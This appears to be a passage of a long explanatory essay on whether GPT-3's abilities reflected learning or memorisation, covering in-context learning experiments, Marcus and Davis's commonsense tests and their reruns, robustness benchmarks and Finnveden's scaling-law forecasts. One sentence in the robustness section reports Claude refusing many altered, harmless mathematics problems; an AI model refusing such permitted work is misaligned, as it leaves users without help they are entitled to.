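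Min and colleagues acknowledge that whether this counts as learning depends on the definition. Their models adapted to the layout and the kind of text in the examples but did not pick up the rule from them, so they learned the task only if learning includes that kind of adaptation. The researchers also inferred that in-context learning may fail on any task whose rule the model has not already absorbed in training, which bears directly on GPT-3's generality.

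The result came from established benchmarks in ordinary language, where a model probably already knows the rule, and the researchers expected labels to matter more on artificial tasks. There were also exceptions to the averages. GPT-J, for example, lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial phrases. Later in 2022, Kim and colleagues objected that consistently reversing the labels lowers classification scores substantially.

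Reversed labels make a sharper test, because the examples then contradict what the model learned in training. If the prompt labels every good review "negative", a model that relies on its training will still answer "positive" for a new good review, while one that follows the examples will answer "negative". *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports this test on several families of models, with different proportions of the labels reversed. The scoring used the true labels, so a model that followed the reversed examples lost accuracy. Large models lost accuracy as more labels were reversed, and small ones mostly did not. The pattern was clearest for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

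This suggests that larger models rely more on what the examples show. The evidence is weaker for the original GPT-3. On two of the datasets, it did no better than chance even with correct labels, so it had no above-chance accuracy to lose when the labels were reversed. The largest InstructGPT model scored above 80% on those two datasets with correct labels. On one other dataset, even small models followed the reversed labels, for reasons the paper does not explain.

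Models do not follow the examples completely, either. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) compares ordinary and reversed labels on the open models LLaMA and Falcon, using the longest prompts the models could take. The models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels. A learner with no preconceptions would do equally well on both, because reversed labels are just as consistent as ordinary ones.

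*Beyond the Black Box* (2024) describes a related method that replaces "positive" and "negative" with meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar". Models adapt to these fairly quickly, depending on their size. They must be learning from the prompt, since nothing else links the text to the labels. But they have little to learn, because they can already distinguish good reviews from bad ones and need the examples only to show which label goes with which. Reversed labels similarly require the model only to swap two answers.

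### What happens inside the network

Other researchers looked for a mechanism. GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of network with attention heads, which are components that let the computation at one token use information from earlier tokens. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues described induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head finds the earlier A and makes the model more likely to predict B. The match can be loose, so that something similar to A leads to something similar to B. Olsson and colleagues thought this worked whatever A and B were, which would make it a real procedure for handling new material. In 2025 Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot prompting depends more on other heads, which build a compact representation of the task. These heads develop out of induction heads during training.

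Other experiments used number problems, in which a prompt might list the pairs (1, 3), (2, 5) and (4, 9) and the network has to work out the value for a new input, here from the rule 2x + 1. Akyürek and colleagues and von Oswald and colleagues showed that attention layers can in principle do this by gradient descent, the method that ordinary training uses to adjust parameters. Deutch and colleagues disputed that language models work this way. Much of the research used small networks trained only on artificial data, so it is better evidence of what transformers can do than of what GPT-3 did. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) points out that most of these problems require only applying a fixed formula to all the examples or finding the one relevant example. It proposes a harder problem, in which the model sees strings from an unknown artificial language and has to work out what other strings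 it can produce.

It may seem that a model with fixed parameters cannot learn anything from a prompt. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, give a neat reason why this is wrong. In each block of a transformer, an attention layer passes its output to a second layer with weights W. Write A(x) for the attention output when the network sees only the question x, and A(C, x) for the output when it also sees the examples C. Then:

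W · A(C, x) = (W + ΔW) · A(x)

ΔW = W · (A(C, x) − A(x)) · A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

The left side of the identity is the result with examples and the original weights, and the right side is the result with no examples and slightly different weights. Adding examples to the prompt therefore has exactly the same effect as a small, temporary change to the parameters. This shows that fixed parameters don't prevent learning. But the identity holds for any text in the prompt, however irrelevant, so experiments are needed to show whether a model learns the right thing.

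### Tests on tasks that nobody has written about

The cleanest experiments use tasks that cannot be in the training text. In 2023, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models sums in number bases other than ten, a test similar to the invented arithmetic of 2020. The models could do some of the sums but did much worse than in base ten, so their skill depended partly on the familiar base.

Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, built tasks from randomly chosen tokens. In one, the model sees a random sequence, then some filler, then the start of the same sequence, and must give the next token. In a harder version, random tokens interrupt the sequence at one point, with different ones each time. In another task, each example is a list of four words followed by one of them, always from the same position, and the model must pick the word in that position from a new list.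 The researchers ran 1,000 trials per task on Pythia, a family of open models that differ in size, and on some of Meta's newer Llama models. The table gives the percentage correct for five of them.

| Task | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a repeated random sequence | 51.8 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| The same, with ten random tokens interrupting it | 8.7 | 45.2 | 76.1 | 70.7 | 93.7 |
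| Give the first word of four | 21.4 | 61.9 | 85.5 | 77.8 | 87.8 |
| Give the second word | 2.8 | 12.8 | 18.4 | 22.4 | 40.0 |
| Give the third word | 2.4 | 23.3 | 23.6 | 29.7 | 33.8 |
| Give the last word | 16.2 | 62.6 | 89.3 | 90.1 | 99.1 |

Memory of the training text cannot explain the top row, because nobody has ever written those sequences. Models with 410 million parameters, a tiny fraction of GPT-3's size, do the task in that row almost perfectly. The rule "Give the second word" in the middle rows is very simple, but the largest Pythia model does no better on it than picking one of the four words at random.

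Niu and colleagues also found that models copied less accurately when the sequences contained rare tokens. For the largest Pythia model, the correlation between accuracy and their measure of rarity was −0.76. A true copying procedure would work equally well on rare and common tokens, so this counts against Olsson and colleagues' claim that A and B can be anything. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is more than memorisation but less than a general algorithm. They accept that memorisation explains many benchmark results. Golchin and colleagues found in 2024 that where few-shot prompts beat zero-shot ones, the scores closely followed how much of the test material the model had memorised.

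The largest recent experiment is de Wynter's *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025), which collected 1.89 million predictions from each of four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. The nine tasks included deciding whether a string has an even number of zeros, whether one string is another reversed, and whether a list of moves leads out of a maze. De Wynter used artificial symbols as far as possible, so that the models had to work out the task from the prompt, and gave the models between 0 and 100 examples.

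Accuracy was usually best with 50 to 100 examples, which fits neither side of the 2020 argument well. If the examples only identified a task the models already knew, a few would be enough, so the models do seem to learn something from the later ones. But if they need that many examples to judge simple strings, they learn more slowly than a person does. In another test, de Wynter replaced the words in the instructions with random words. With enough examples, the models did nearly as well as with proper instructions, which is further evidence that they were getting the task from the examples.

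The models' learning was not very robust. Averaged over the models, the best accuracy was 94% for finding a fixed pattern in a string, but 63% for the maze and 61% for reversal, where guessing gives about 50%. Accuracy also fell as the test questions became less like the examples, and it fell most when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but a weak one. De Wynter's standard is stricter than that of the usual mathematical theory of learning, which does not require a learner to cope with questions from a different source than its examples. Older methods such as decision trees beat the models' average on half of the tasks, but they had 2,000 training examples, while the models had at most 100.

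These figures are a poor guide to the best models of 2026. The models De Wynter tested came out in 2023 and 2024, and they did not include reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. De Wynter expected reasoning models to do better on the same tasks but still struggle with complex tasks and unfamiliar questions. The older view remains common in textbook explanations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes examples as activating the right part of the knowledge in a model's parameters, and says this originally required around 100 billion parameters. The first row of the table shows that at least the simplest kind of in-context learning needs far fewer.

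### From breadth to growth

If GPT-3 mostly recognised tasks from its training text, the range of tasks it could do shows how much that text covered. Sharif Shameem's to-do list app fits this explanation, because to-do lists are a standard exercise in programming tutorials. A larger model would recognise more tasks and do them more reliably. That could still bring rapid progress, since people have written about most of the work they do. But progress should be slower where there is little text to learn from, and a long list of tasks the model can do would not show that it could handle a new one.

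If GPT-3 mostly learned from its examples, the argument for rapid growth would be much stronger. An improvement in the ability to learn would help with every task at once, including tasks that its training text didn't cover. After seeing GPT-3 do many different tasks, we could then reasonably expect it to do new ones.

The experiments suggest that models of GPT-3's generation relied mainly on recognition on ordinary benchmarks, but could also learn simple new patterns from a prompt. Larger models were generally better at learning these patterns, though the improvement was uneven. The largest Pythia model in the table has about thirty times as many parameters as the one with 410 million. Between the two, accuracy rose from 45% to 71% on the interrupted sequences, though a model of intermediate size scored higher, and from 13% to 22% on giving the second word. Pythia is much smaller than GPT-3,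 and Llama 3.1 does better with fewer parameters than the largest Pythia model, so size is not all that matters. Still, this is the kind of learning that would let a model go beyond its training text, and it did not improve very rapidly with scale in these tests.

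## Failed prompts as evidence of brittle performance, from 2020

Some early users showed off working apps built with GPT-3, while others collected its mistakes. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of purely statistical AI, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published the best-known collection in August 2020.

### Marcus and Davis's test

OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. Most were the beginning of a short story, which GPT-3 had to continue sensibly. *GPT-3, Bloviator*, their article in MIT Technology Review, groups the failures under biological, physical, social and psychological reasoning, keeping track of objects and people, and non sequiturs.

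In one story, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3's continuation suggested removing the door and cutting the door in half with a table saw. In a third, its continuation had a lawyer wear a bathing suit to court. Another prompt described a visit to the dry cleaner's and asked where the narrator's clothes were. GPT-3 wrote, "I have a lot of clothes."

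Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learns correlations between words and nothing about the world. They thought it treated grape juice as a poison because stories about people who drink something they can't smell often end that way. They also made a claim about progress, which matters more for the argument of July 2020. GPT-2 had the same weaknesses, they wrote, and a hundred times more data had helped "but only a bit". (It was the number of parameters that had grown about a hundredfold.)

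### What the list can't show

The full record is in Marcus and Davis (2020), *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. It lists 157 tests of about 80 distinct prompts, nearly all run at two temperature settings. At 0, GPT-3 always picks the most probable next token, so a prompt gets the same continuation every time. At 0.7, it picks partly at random. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

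The 45% covers only the prompts that Marcus and Davis kept after a first round of testing, so it isn't the failure rate for everything they tried. They first ran their prompts on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used some version of GPT-3, and dropped every prompt that the game continued reasonably, without keeping count. The failure rate for everything they tried would be roughly 22% if they dropped 80 prompts, and about 4% if they dropped 800. They wrote that the tests were not "either a representative or a systematic sample of anything" and called their totals "essentially meaningless".

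The filtering also shows how unstable the results were. The prompts on the list had all failed in AI Dungeon, yet GPT-3 passed almost half when Summers-Stay ran them. The two settings also often gave different results. The sawn door in the magazine came from the run at temperature 0. In the other run, GPT-3 suggested taking the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. In a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, GPT-3 did well at temperature 0, but the magazine printed the other run, which drifted into nonsense about a cremation association.

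Some of the grading is debatable too. In one prompt, a diner tries to drink soup with a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner ask a neighbour to share a spoon, and Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because people don't do that in restaurants. But the story was already absurd, so an absurd continuation may be the natural one.

Marcus and Davis expected readers to object that better prompts would get better answers, and they gave an example. When they rewrote the grape juice story as a two-option question about which mixtures are dangerous, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe", though a guess would be right half the time. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a LessWrong post, describes a similar result with questions that Marcus had used against GPT-2. Its author framed them as a conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking, and GPT-3 answered them all well. Marcus and Davis replied that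 users can't know in advance which wording will work. This is a good reason not to rely on GPT-3, but GPT-3 could still have the ability.

### The reruns of 2022

The blogger Scott Alexander tried the old prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 in *My Bet* (2022). The new model correctly answered between five and seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly he graded. He gave it 4.5 out of 6 on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. Its answers now removed the legs of the table and placed the clothes at the dry cleaner's. Alexander saw a cycle in which Marcus finds tasks that supposedly need real intelligence, a bigger model does them a year or two later, and critics find slightly harder ones.

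In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that the chance of a right answer on any given example had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But he saw "zero qualitative change", because the systems still had no internal model of the world. He also thought the result on six prompts might be a fluke, and offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access.

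In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) pointed out a flaw in Alexander's method. He had retested only failures, so he could find improvement but not deterioration. If a model got every prompt right half the time, at random, and never changed, rerunning six of its failures would still produce four or more successes about a third of the time.

Davis and Marcus therefore reran all 80 prompts on text-davinci-002, a newer version of GPT-3. The success rate rose only from 45% to 50%. The new model gave fewer bizarre answers, but it also got some things wrong that the old one had got right. For example, when two of six frogs leave a log and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered in 2020 that there are seven, but in 2022 it answered five.

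This was a fairer test than Alexander's, but it used too few prompts to measure progress. A rough 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 18. It also still used the prompts that had survived the AI Dungeon filter. GPT-4 answered all fifteen of Alexander's prompts correctly in 2023, but by then they had been on the web for years and might have been in its training data.

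Model size also probably doesn't explain the improvement Alexander saw. In January 2022 OpenAI had made InstructGPT, its instruction-following version of GPT-3, the default for its customers. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes fine-tuning GPT-3 on sample answers that people wrote and on their rankings of the model's outputs. This took less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training. The rankers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI thought the method mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had. If so, some of the failures of 2020 happened because a pure text predictor is hard to prompt, and a small change in training removed them.

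### Smith's charge of patched answers

Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College, had a more suspicious explanation for the better answers. In January 2022 he reported asking GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. It answered yes twice, no once, and once, "That depends. Do you have a TV?" On 18 March he asked twice more and got the same sensible "no" both times. He then tried new questions, and several of the bad answers had improved by the next day. For example, GPT-3 first gave no definite answer on whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, but chose the match a day later.

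Smith had read that OpenAI used about 40 contractors to label data. In Mind Matters' *The AI Illusion* (2022), he concluded that they were probably writing good answers to questions GPT-3 had got wrong. As further evidence, he reported that when he changed the campfire question to a choice between a box and a match, GPT-3 again answered that it depends.

*Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, repeated the charge and then added a correction. An OpenAI spokesperson had told a reporter that the company "does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers", and Smith said he had been mistaken. The contractors had produced training data for InstructGPT.

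The change of default model in late January could explain why the answers improved between January and March. OpenAI also released text-davinci-002 around the time of Smith's retest (on 15 March, according to the forum post *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*), and nobody has established which version he used. The overnight changes are probably due to chance. A commenter on Gelman's blog asked the campfire question several times in a row and got different answers, one of which allowed either a match or a bat. Smith, like Alexander, had mostly retested questions with poor first answers, so any change was likely to be an improvement. Alexander had also checked for patching by trying a similar question alongside each old prompt, and he found no sign of it.

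### Repeated runs and altered questions

All these disputes have the same statistical problem. Suppose a model continues a prompt correctly with probability *p*, and someone runs the prompt *k* times:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

chance of at least one failure = 1 − *p*^*k*

In 20 runs, a model that is right only 10% of the time has an 88% chance of at least one success, which an enthusiast can present as impressive. A critic has the same chance of finding at least one silly failure from a model that is right 90% of the time. Davis describes his later collection, *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure". He had left out about ten runs of one story in which GPT-3 was right.

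Researchers can address this by running the prompt many times and reporting how often the model succeeds. With 100 runs, the standard error of the success rate is at most 5 percentage points. But this measures success with only one wording of one question. Researchers can also reword the question to see whether the wording caused the failures, and change its names and numbers to see whether the model has memorised the answer.

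*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) turns this into a definition. Take a problem that a model always gets right, with accuracy *a*₀ = 1, and measure its accuracy *a*ᵩ on each kind of rewrite φ. The rewrites include new wording, new names, typing errors and irrelevant information. The largest drop is

Δ = max over φ of (*a*₀ − *a*ᵩ)

The success counts as robust if Δ is at most 0.10 and spurious if Δ is at least 0.25. The rule needs many runs for each rewrite, because the worst of several noisy measurements can look bad by chance.

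The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They tested 25 models, and most did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested.

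Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant details. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Scores fell by up to 65% on problems like this, and even the score of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell significantly. The researchers suggested that the models were copying steps from their training data rather than reasoning.

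They were also struck by how much scores varied between the 50 sets of questions, by more than 12 points for one Google model, but chance alone could produce a gap that large. A model with an 80% chance of getting each of 100 independent questions right would typically show a gap of about 18 points between its best and worst of 50 sets.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the name-and-number test on 20 of the models. They used a statistical model that allows for some templates being harder than others:

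log-odds of a correct answer = *a*ᵢ + *bV* + *cγ*

Here *a*ᵢ is how easy template *i* is, *V* is 1 for an altered question and 0 for an original, and *γ* measures how large the question's numbers are. A negative *b* means that altering a question makes it harder. Without the *γ* term, altering a question had a statistically significant effect for only 8 of the 20 models. The altered questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this removed the effect in 4 of those 8. One small Microsoft model no longer did worse on altered questions when it wrote a program to do the sums, so its earlier errors seem to have been in arithmetic. But with only 100 original questions, the test could easily miss a small real drop, and every model tested had fewer than 30 billion parameters.

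Tests on newer models give mixed results:

- In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, lost 1.3 points on altered versions of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems when it reasoned step by step.
- *GSM-SEM* (2026) reports larger losses from rewriting the meaning of grade-school problems as well as the wording. Grok 3, a 2025 model from xAI, lost between 1% and 14%, depending on how strictly the researchers filtered the rewrites.
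- *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 changes to the text of harder problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The leading models mostly coped, while open-weight models lost up to 54% on average. Anthropic's Claude was an exception among the leaders because it refused many of the altered prompts.

A refusal counts as a wrong answer, but it is weak evidence of whether Claude could have done the mathematics. When a model fails an altered question, someone still needs to look at why.

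### ARC-AGI-3 and what failure predicts

A recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that puts a model in unfamiliar interactive puzzles without telling it the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation designs the test around tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. When the foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the puzzles and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that ARC Prize had verified the perfect score. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

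The near-total failure in March therefore did not show a lasting limit. The foundation had chosen puzzles that models could not then do, much as Marcus and Davis kept only the prompts that AI Dungeon got wrong. Scores on a test chosen this way start near zero, however close the models are to passing. The gain may also overstate general progress, because developers could train their models on similar puzzles once they knew what the test was like. Scores on an earlier version, ARC-AGI-2, also rose from near zero, but over about 18 months, from 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 to 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

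The same model scored 30 points higher with the adapted setup than with the standard one, so its lower score partly measured the software around it, as in the grape juice problem. The adapted setup may also have done some of the work that the standard one leaves to the model. The fair way to measure growth is to compare scores on the standard setup, which still rose from under 1% to 79% in eight months.

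GPT-3's brittleness in 2020 is very weak evidence about how fast AI capability was growing. It shows that GPT-3 was less capable than the best demonstrations suggested, but estimating a growth rate requires at least two measurements. Alexander made a similar argument in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*. If GPT-2 could solve 20% of all reasoning problems and GPT-3 could solve 40%, both would fail constantly, but a later model might still reach 100%. He turned down Marcus's bet because he also expected GPT-4 to make plenty of mistakes.

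Brittleness would be evidence against rapid growth if it persisted across generations of models. To show this, researchers would have to write new questions of the same kinds for each generation, run them many times, and find that the failure rate hardly changed. Marcus and Davis believed brittleness had persisted from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but they had not run a matched set of questions on both models.

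## Forecasts from GPT-3's curves and the dispute over its place in the trend, 2020 to 2021

The GPT-3 paper reports all eight models' scores on the same tests, which gave forecasters curves to extend. In 2020 Lukas Finnveden extended them to models far larger than GPT-3. Other readers thought many of the same curves had nearly stopped rising. A year later, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued about whether GPT-3 had departed from the trend. Much of the disagreement was about how to use a formula from January 2020 that relates loss to compute.

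### The scaling law for compute

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and looked for simple formulas that fit the results. For training compute they found:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

L is the loss, C is the compute in petaflop/s-days and C₀ is a fitted constant, 3.1 × 10⁸. The formula applies when developers have plenty of data and choose the best model size for each compute budget.

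With ten times the compute, the loss becomes

L(10C) = 10^(−0.050) × L(C) ≈ 0.89 × L(C)

Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, whatever the starting point. A loss of 2.00 would fall to 1.78 with ten times the compute and to 1.59 with a hundred times. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

The formula fits over eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of compute, and the shape of the network hardly matters. Kaplan and colleagues fitted it to models less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size, but it extrapolated well. For GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days it gives a loss of 1.76, and the curve in the GPT-3 paper gives 1.73, although the two curves come from different test texts.

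The formula can't hold forever, because it lets the loss fall toward zero, and no model can predict text perfectly. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, therefore prefer a formula with a constant, L = E + K × C^(−γ), where E is the irreducible loss. They found that leaving out the constant can make an exponent look less than half its true size. If a model has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.0 is irreducible, and more compute halves the rest, the total falls by only a quarter, to 1.5. So an 11% cut in total loss may be a larger improvement than it sounds.

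### What the loss leaves out

The scaling law relates compute to loss, but not to performance on any particular task. Forecasting whether a model will be able to do a task also requires measuring how scores on that task change as the loss falls. The loss is an average over every token in the test text, so an 11% drop could mean that a model has become slightly better at everything or much better at a few things.

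A smooth loss curve like GPT-3's is also weak evidence, by itself, that a model's reasoning is improving. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small networks on random walks among about 8,000 points, linked at random by about 50,000 connections. Each step moved from a point to one of its neighbours, so the networks had nothing to learn except which points were connected. The loss still followed power laws, the same kind of formula as Kaplan and colleagues', and the fits were about as good as for natural language.

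### Finnveden's method

Lukas Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, supplied the missing connection between loss and test scores by plotting the few-shot results of the eight GPT-3 models against each model's loss rather than its size. OpenAI had trained all eight on 300 billion tokens, far more than the small models needed and barely enough for the largest. The small models were therefore unusually good for their size, so a plot against size would understate the benefit of making models larger.

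Tests differ in how much a guess would score, so he put them on a common scale:

normalised score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

On a two-option test with a maximum of 100%, for example, a raw score of 75% becomes 0.5. Where the GPT-3 paper reported human performance, he assumed a maximum about 5% above it. He had no good figure for translation, so he guessed.

He then averaged the scores within each of 11 categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic, and gave each category equal weight. In OpenAI's average over all benchmarks, progress seems to speed up at the largest model sizes, but most of that acceleration disappeared with equal weights. Arithmetic had ten benchmarks, while the average category had about four and a half, so the sudden gains in arithmetic had counted for too much in OpenAI's average. Equal weighting also has odd effects, since the single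 SAT analogy test then counts as much as all eight SuperGLUE tasks together.

Scores in most categories rose in a roughly straight line as the logarithm of the loss fell. The exceptions were arithmetic and word scrambling, which stayed near zero and then rose fast, and ANLI, on which even GPT-3 had barely started to improve. Finnveden extended the trends in the other categories with straight lines, which he expected to be too optimistic above 90%. He also fitted S-curves to every category except ANLI. These curves rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again near the maximum. They were his middle guess, and he thought they were more likely to be too low than too high.

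The last step was to convert loss into compute and money. Finnveden used another formula from Kaplan and colleagues, which gives the loss for N parameters and D tokens:

L(N, D) = [(N₀/N)^(*a*/*b*) + D₀/D]^*b*

N₀, D₀, *a* and *b* are fitted constants, and *a*/*b* is about 0.74. Training takes about 6ND operations, and reaching a given loss with the least compute requires increasing the data in proportion to N^0.74. Compute then grows as N^1.74, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows about 14 times as many parameters.

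Finnveden did not use the simpler law for compute because the two laws eventually contradict each other. Under the compute law, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data only as C^0.27. But a model that grows as C^0.73 needs data that grows as (C^0.73)^0.74, or about C^0.54, to avoid overfitting. At around a trillion parameters, the compute law starts to predict lower losses than the other law allows for that amount of compute. He chose the more pessimistic law for larger models. Even at GPT-3's size the conversion was rough, because by his method GPT-3 had used about six times as much compute as it needed to reach its loss.

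### The forecasts

Finnveden assumed that a dollar bought 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, so $1 billion would pay for roughly 760 times GPT-3's training compute. The table gives his expectations for near-optimal scores on these benchmarks, with approximate costs at 2020 prices.

| Compute relative to GPT-3 | Cost | Would scores be near-optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | $100 million | He would be somewhat surprised |
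| 1,000 times | $1 billion | He thought it would take at least this much |
| 10,000 times | $10 billion | Possibly |
| 100,000 to 1 million times | $100 billion to $1 trillion | More likely than not |

After allowing for better software and possible shortages of data, he reduced the last cost to between $10 billion and $100 billion. If hardware kept getting cheaper for five to ten years, it might fall to between $1 billion and $10 billion. He expected a model at that level to be more than good enough to automate customer service, telemarketing, scheduling and routine research assistance, although deployment could take years. He doubted that such a model could do most of the work in the economy.

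Finnveden also compared his curves with a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated, partly from the computing power of the human brain, how many parameters a network would need to transform the economy. Her median was close to the size at which his curves reached the maximum benchmark scores. He counted this as some evidence for her estimate, but it is weak evidence, because her 80% range ran from GPT-3's size to more than a million times that.

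Finnveden concluded that GPT-3 continued the trend set by smaller models and did not accelerate it. Performance on arithmetic and word scrambling had jumped, but he suspected that these were narrow tasks that become easy once a model learns the trick. He therefore thought it less likely that scaling alone would produce a very large surprise on a wide range of tasks. He did not rule out surprises from new algorithms, and he pointed out that a sudden increase in spending could still cause a sudden increase in performance, as it arguably had with GPT-3.

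### How the forecasts turned out

In April 2022 Finnveden added Google's PaLM to his graph in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, using about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, or eight times GPT-3's compute. Its results therefore tested less than the first of the five or six orders of magnitude that the forecast covered.

In May 2023 he added PaLM 2 and GPT-4, although he had GPT-4's scores for only a handful of the benchmarks. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short scene, GPT-3 had scored 79.3% and GPT-4 scored 95.3%, about the same as people. On WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, the score rose from 77.7% to 87.5%. His general expectation of steady gains held up, and scores on some tests came close to the maximum within three years. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's training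 compute, so these scores can't show whether his curves gave the right amount of progress for each tenfold increase in compute.

His cost estimates were probably too high. They relied on the 2020 scaling law, and DeepMind's 2022 correction, known as Chinchilla, implied faster progress for the same compute. One reader of the PaLM post compared the two laws by eye and estimated that results needing 10²⁷ operations under the old law would need only 10²⁵ under the new one. If that is roughly right, one change in how developers divide compute between parameters and data reduced the forecast compute requirement by a factor of a hundred.

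The shape of the curves was another source of error. Forecasting with a fixed-shape S-curve requires assuming that the speed of a model's early progress on a test predicts the speed at which it will approach the maximum score. In the discussion of the 2023 update, Finnveden thought it plausible that the two speeds are unrelated, which would explain why a more flexible curve fits the data better. Early data would then be a poor guide to when a benchmark will be solved, even if it shows that progress has begun.

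### Human scores and human ability

A researcher in natural language processing, the field that builds systems to handle human language, commented on Finnveden's post. They argued that even a correct forecast of benchmark scores might not mean much, because matching the human score on a benchmark is a much weaker achievement than matching humans at the task.

Ambiguous questions often limit the human score on a test. Suppose that 20% of the questions are ambiguous and people split evenly on them. A careful person will agree with the official answers on the 80% that are clear and on half of the rest, for a score of 90%. A model that gets the clear questions right and flips a coin on the others will also score 90%, even though the person has a reason for each choice. The researcher thought that scores on many popular datasets could no longer separate models from careful people, including some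 datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another.

Programs that parse sentences already made fewer errors on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text with grammatical labels, than the people who labelled it. The researcher argued that this did not solve syntax, because the programs only output grammatical trees and nobody knew how to get from those trees to an understanding of the text. Similarly, fine-tuned models were already near the human score on SuperGLUE in 2020 without having a transformative effect.

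Performance in a job is harder to measure than performance on a test. A journalist has to decide what is news, find sources and judge whom to believe, so readers' failure to tell GPT-3's articles from human ones is weak evidence that it could do the job. The researcher recommended tests that change a question slightly to see whether the answer changes as it should, or that search for questions people get right and the model gets wrong. Models do much worse on these tests. ANLI is partly a test of this kind, and GPT-3 scored near the bottom on it even though the questions had been written to fool other models.

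Finnveden accepted that even a GPT-3 with a million times more compute would not do a journalist's job as well as a person. But he thought that beating people on every question was too strict a standard. Computers were beating the best chess players in the 1990s, yet for about 20 years a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone in some situations. By that standard, chess programs would not have counted as better than people until two decades later. He also thought few-shot scores were better evidence of general ability than fine-tuned scores, because a model that sees only a few examples has little chance to learn the quirks of one dataset.

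Both points seem right. Finnveden's curves are reasonable evidence that many language skills were improving together, but poor evidence of when a model could replace anyone. The researcher's objection gets stronger as scores approach the human level, which is where Finnveden's forecast mattered most.

### Curves that looked almost flat

The blogger nostalgebraist, who had called the GPT-3 paper disappointing, went through its graphs one benchmark at a time and reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Finnveden. On many tasks, few-shot scores had almost stopped rising by 175 billion parameters and were still well below those of fine-tuned models. He listed ANLI, at least five of the six reading comprehension tests, two science and physics tests, and the test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Results on others, such as the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, were too noisy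 to tell whether scale helped a lot or not at all. He saw more promising trends in translation, filling in missing words and some commonsense tests. He argued that the steady rise in the average hid these differences, and he saw no clear route from few-shot prompting to human-level performance on most tasks.

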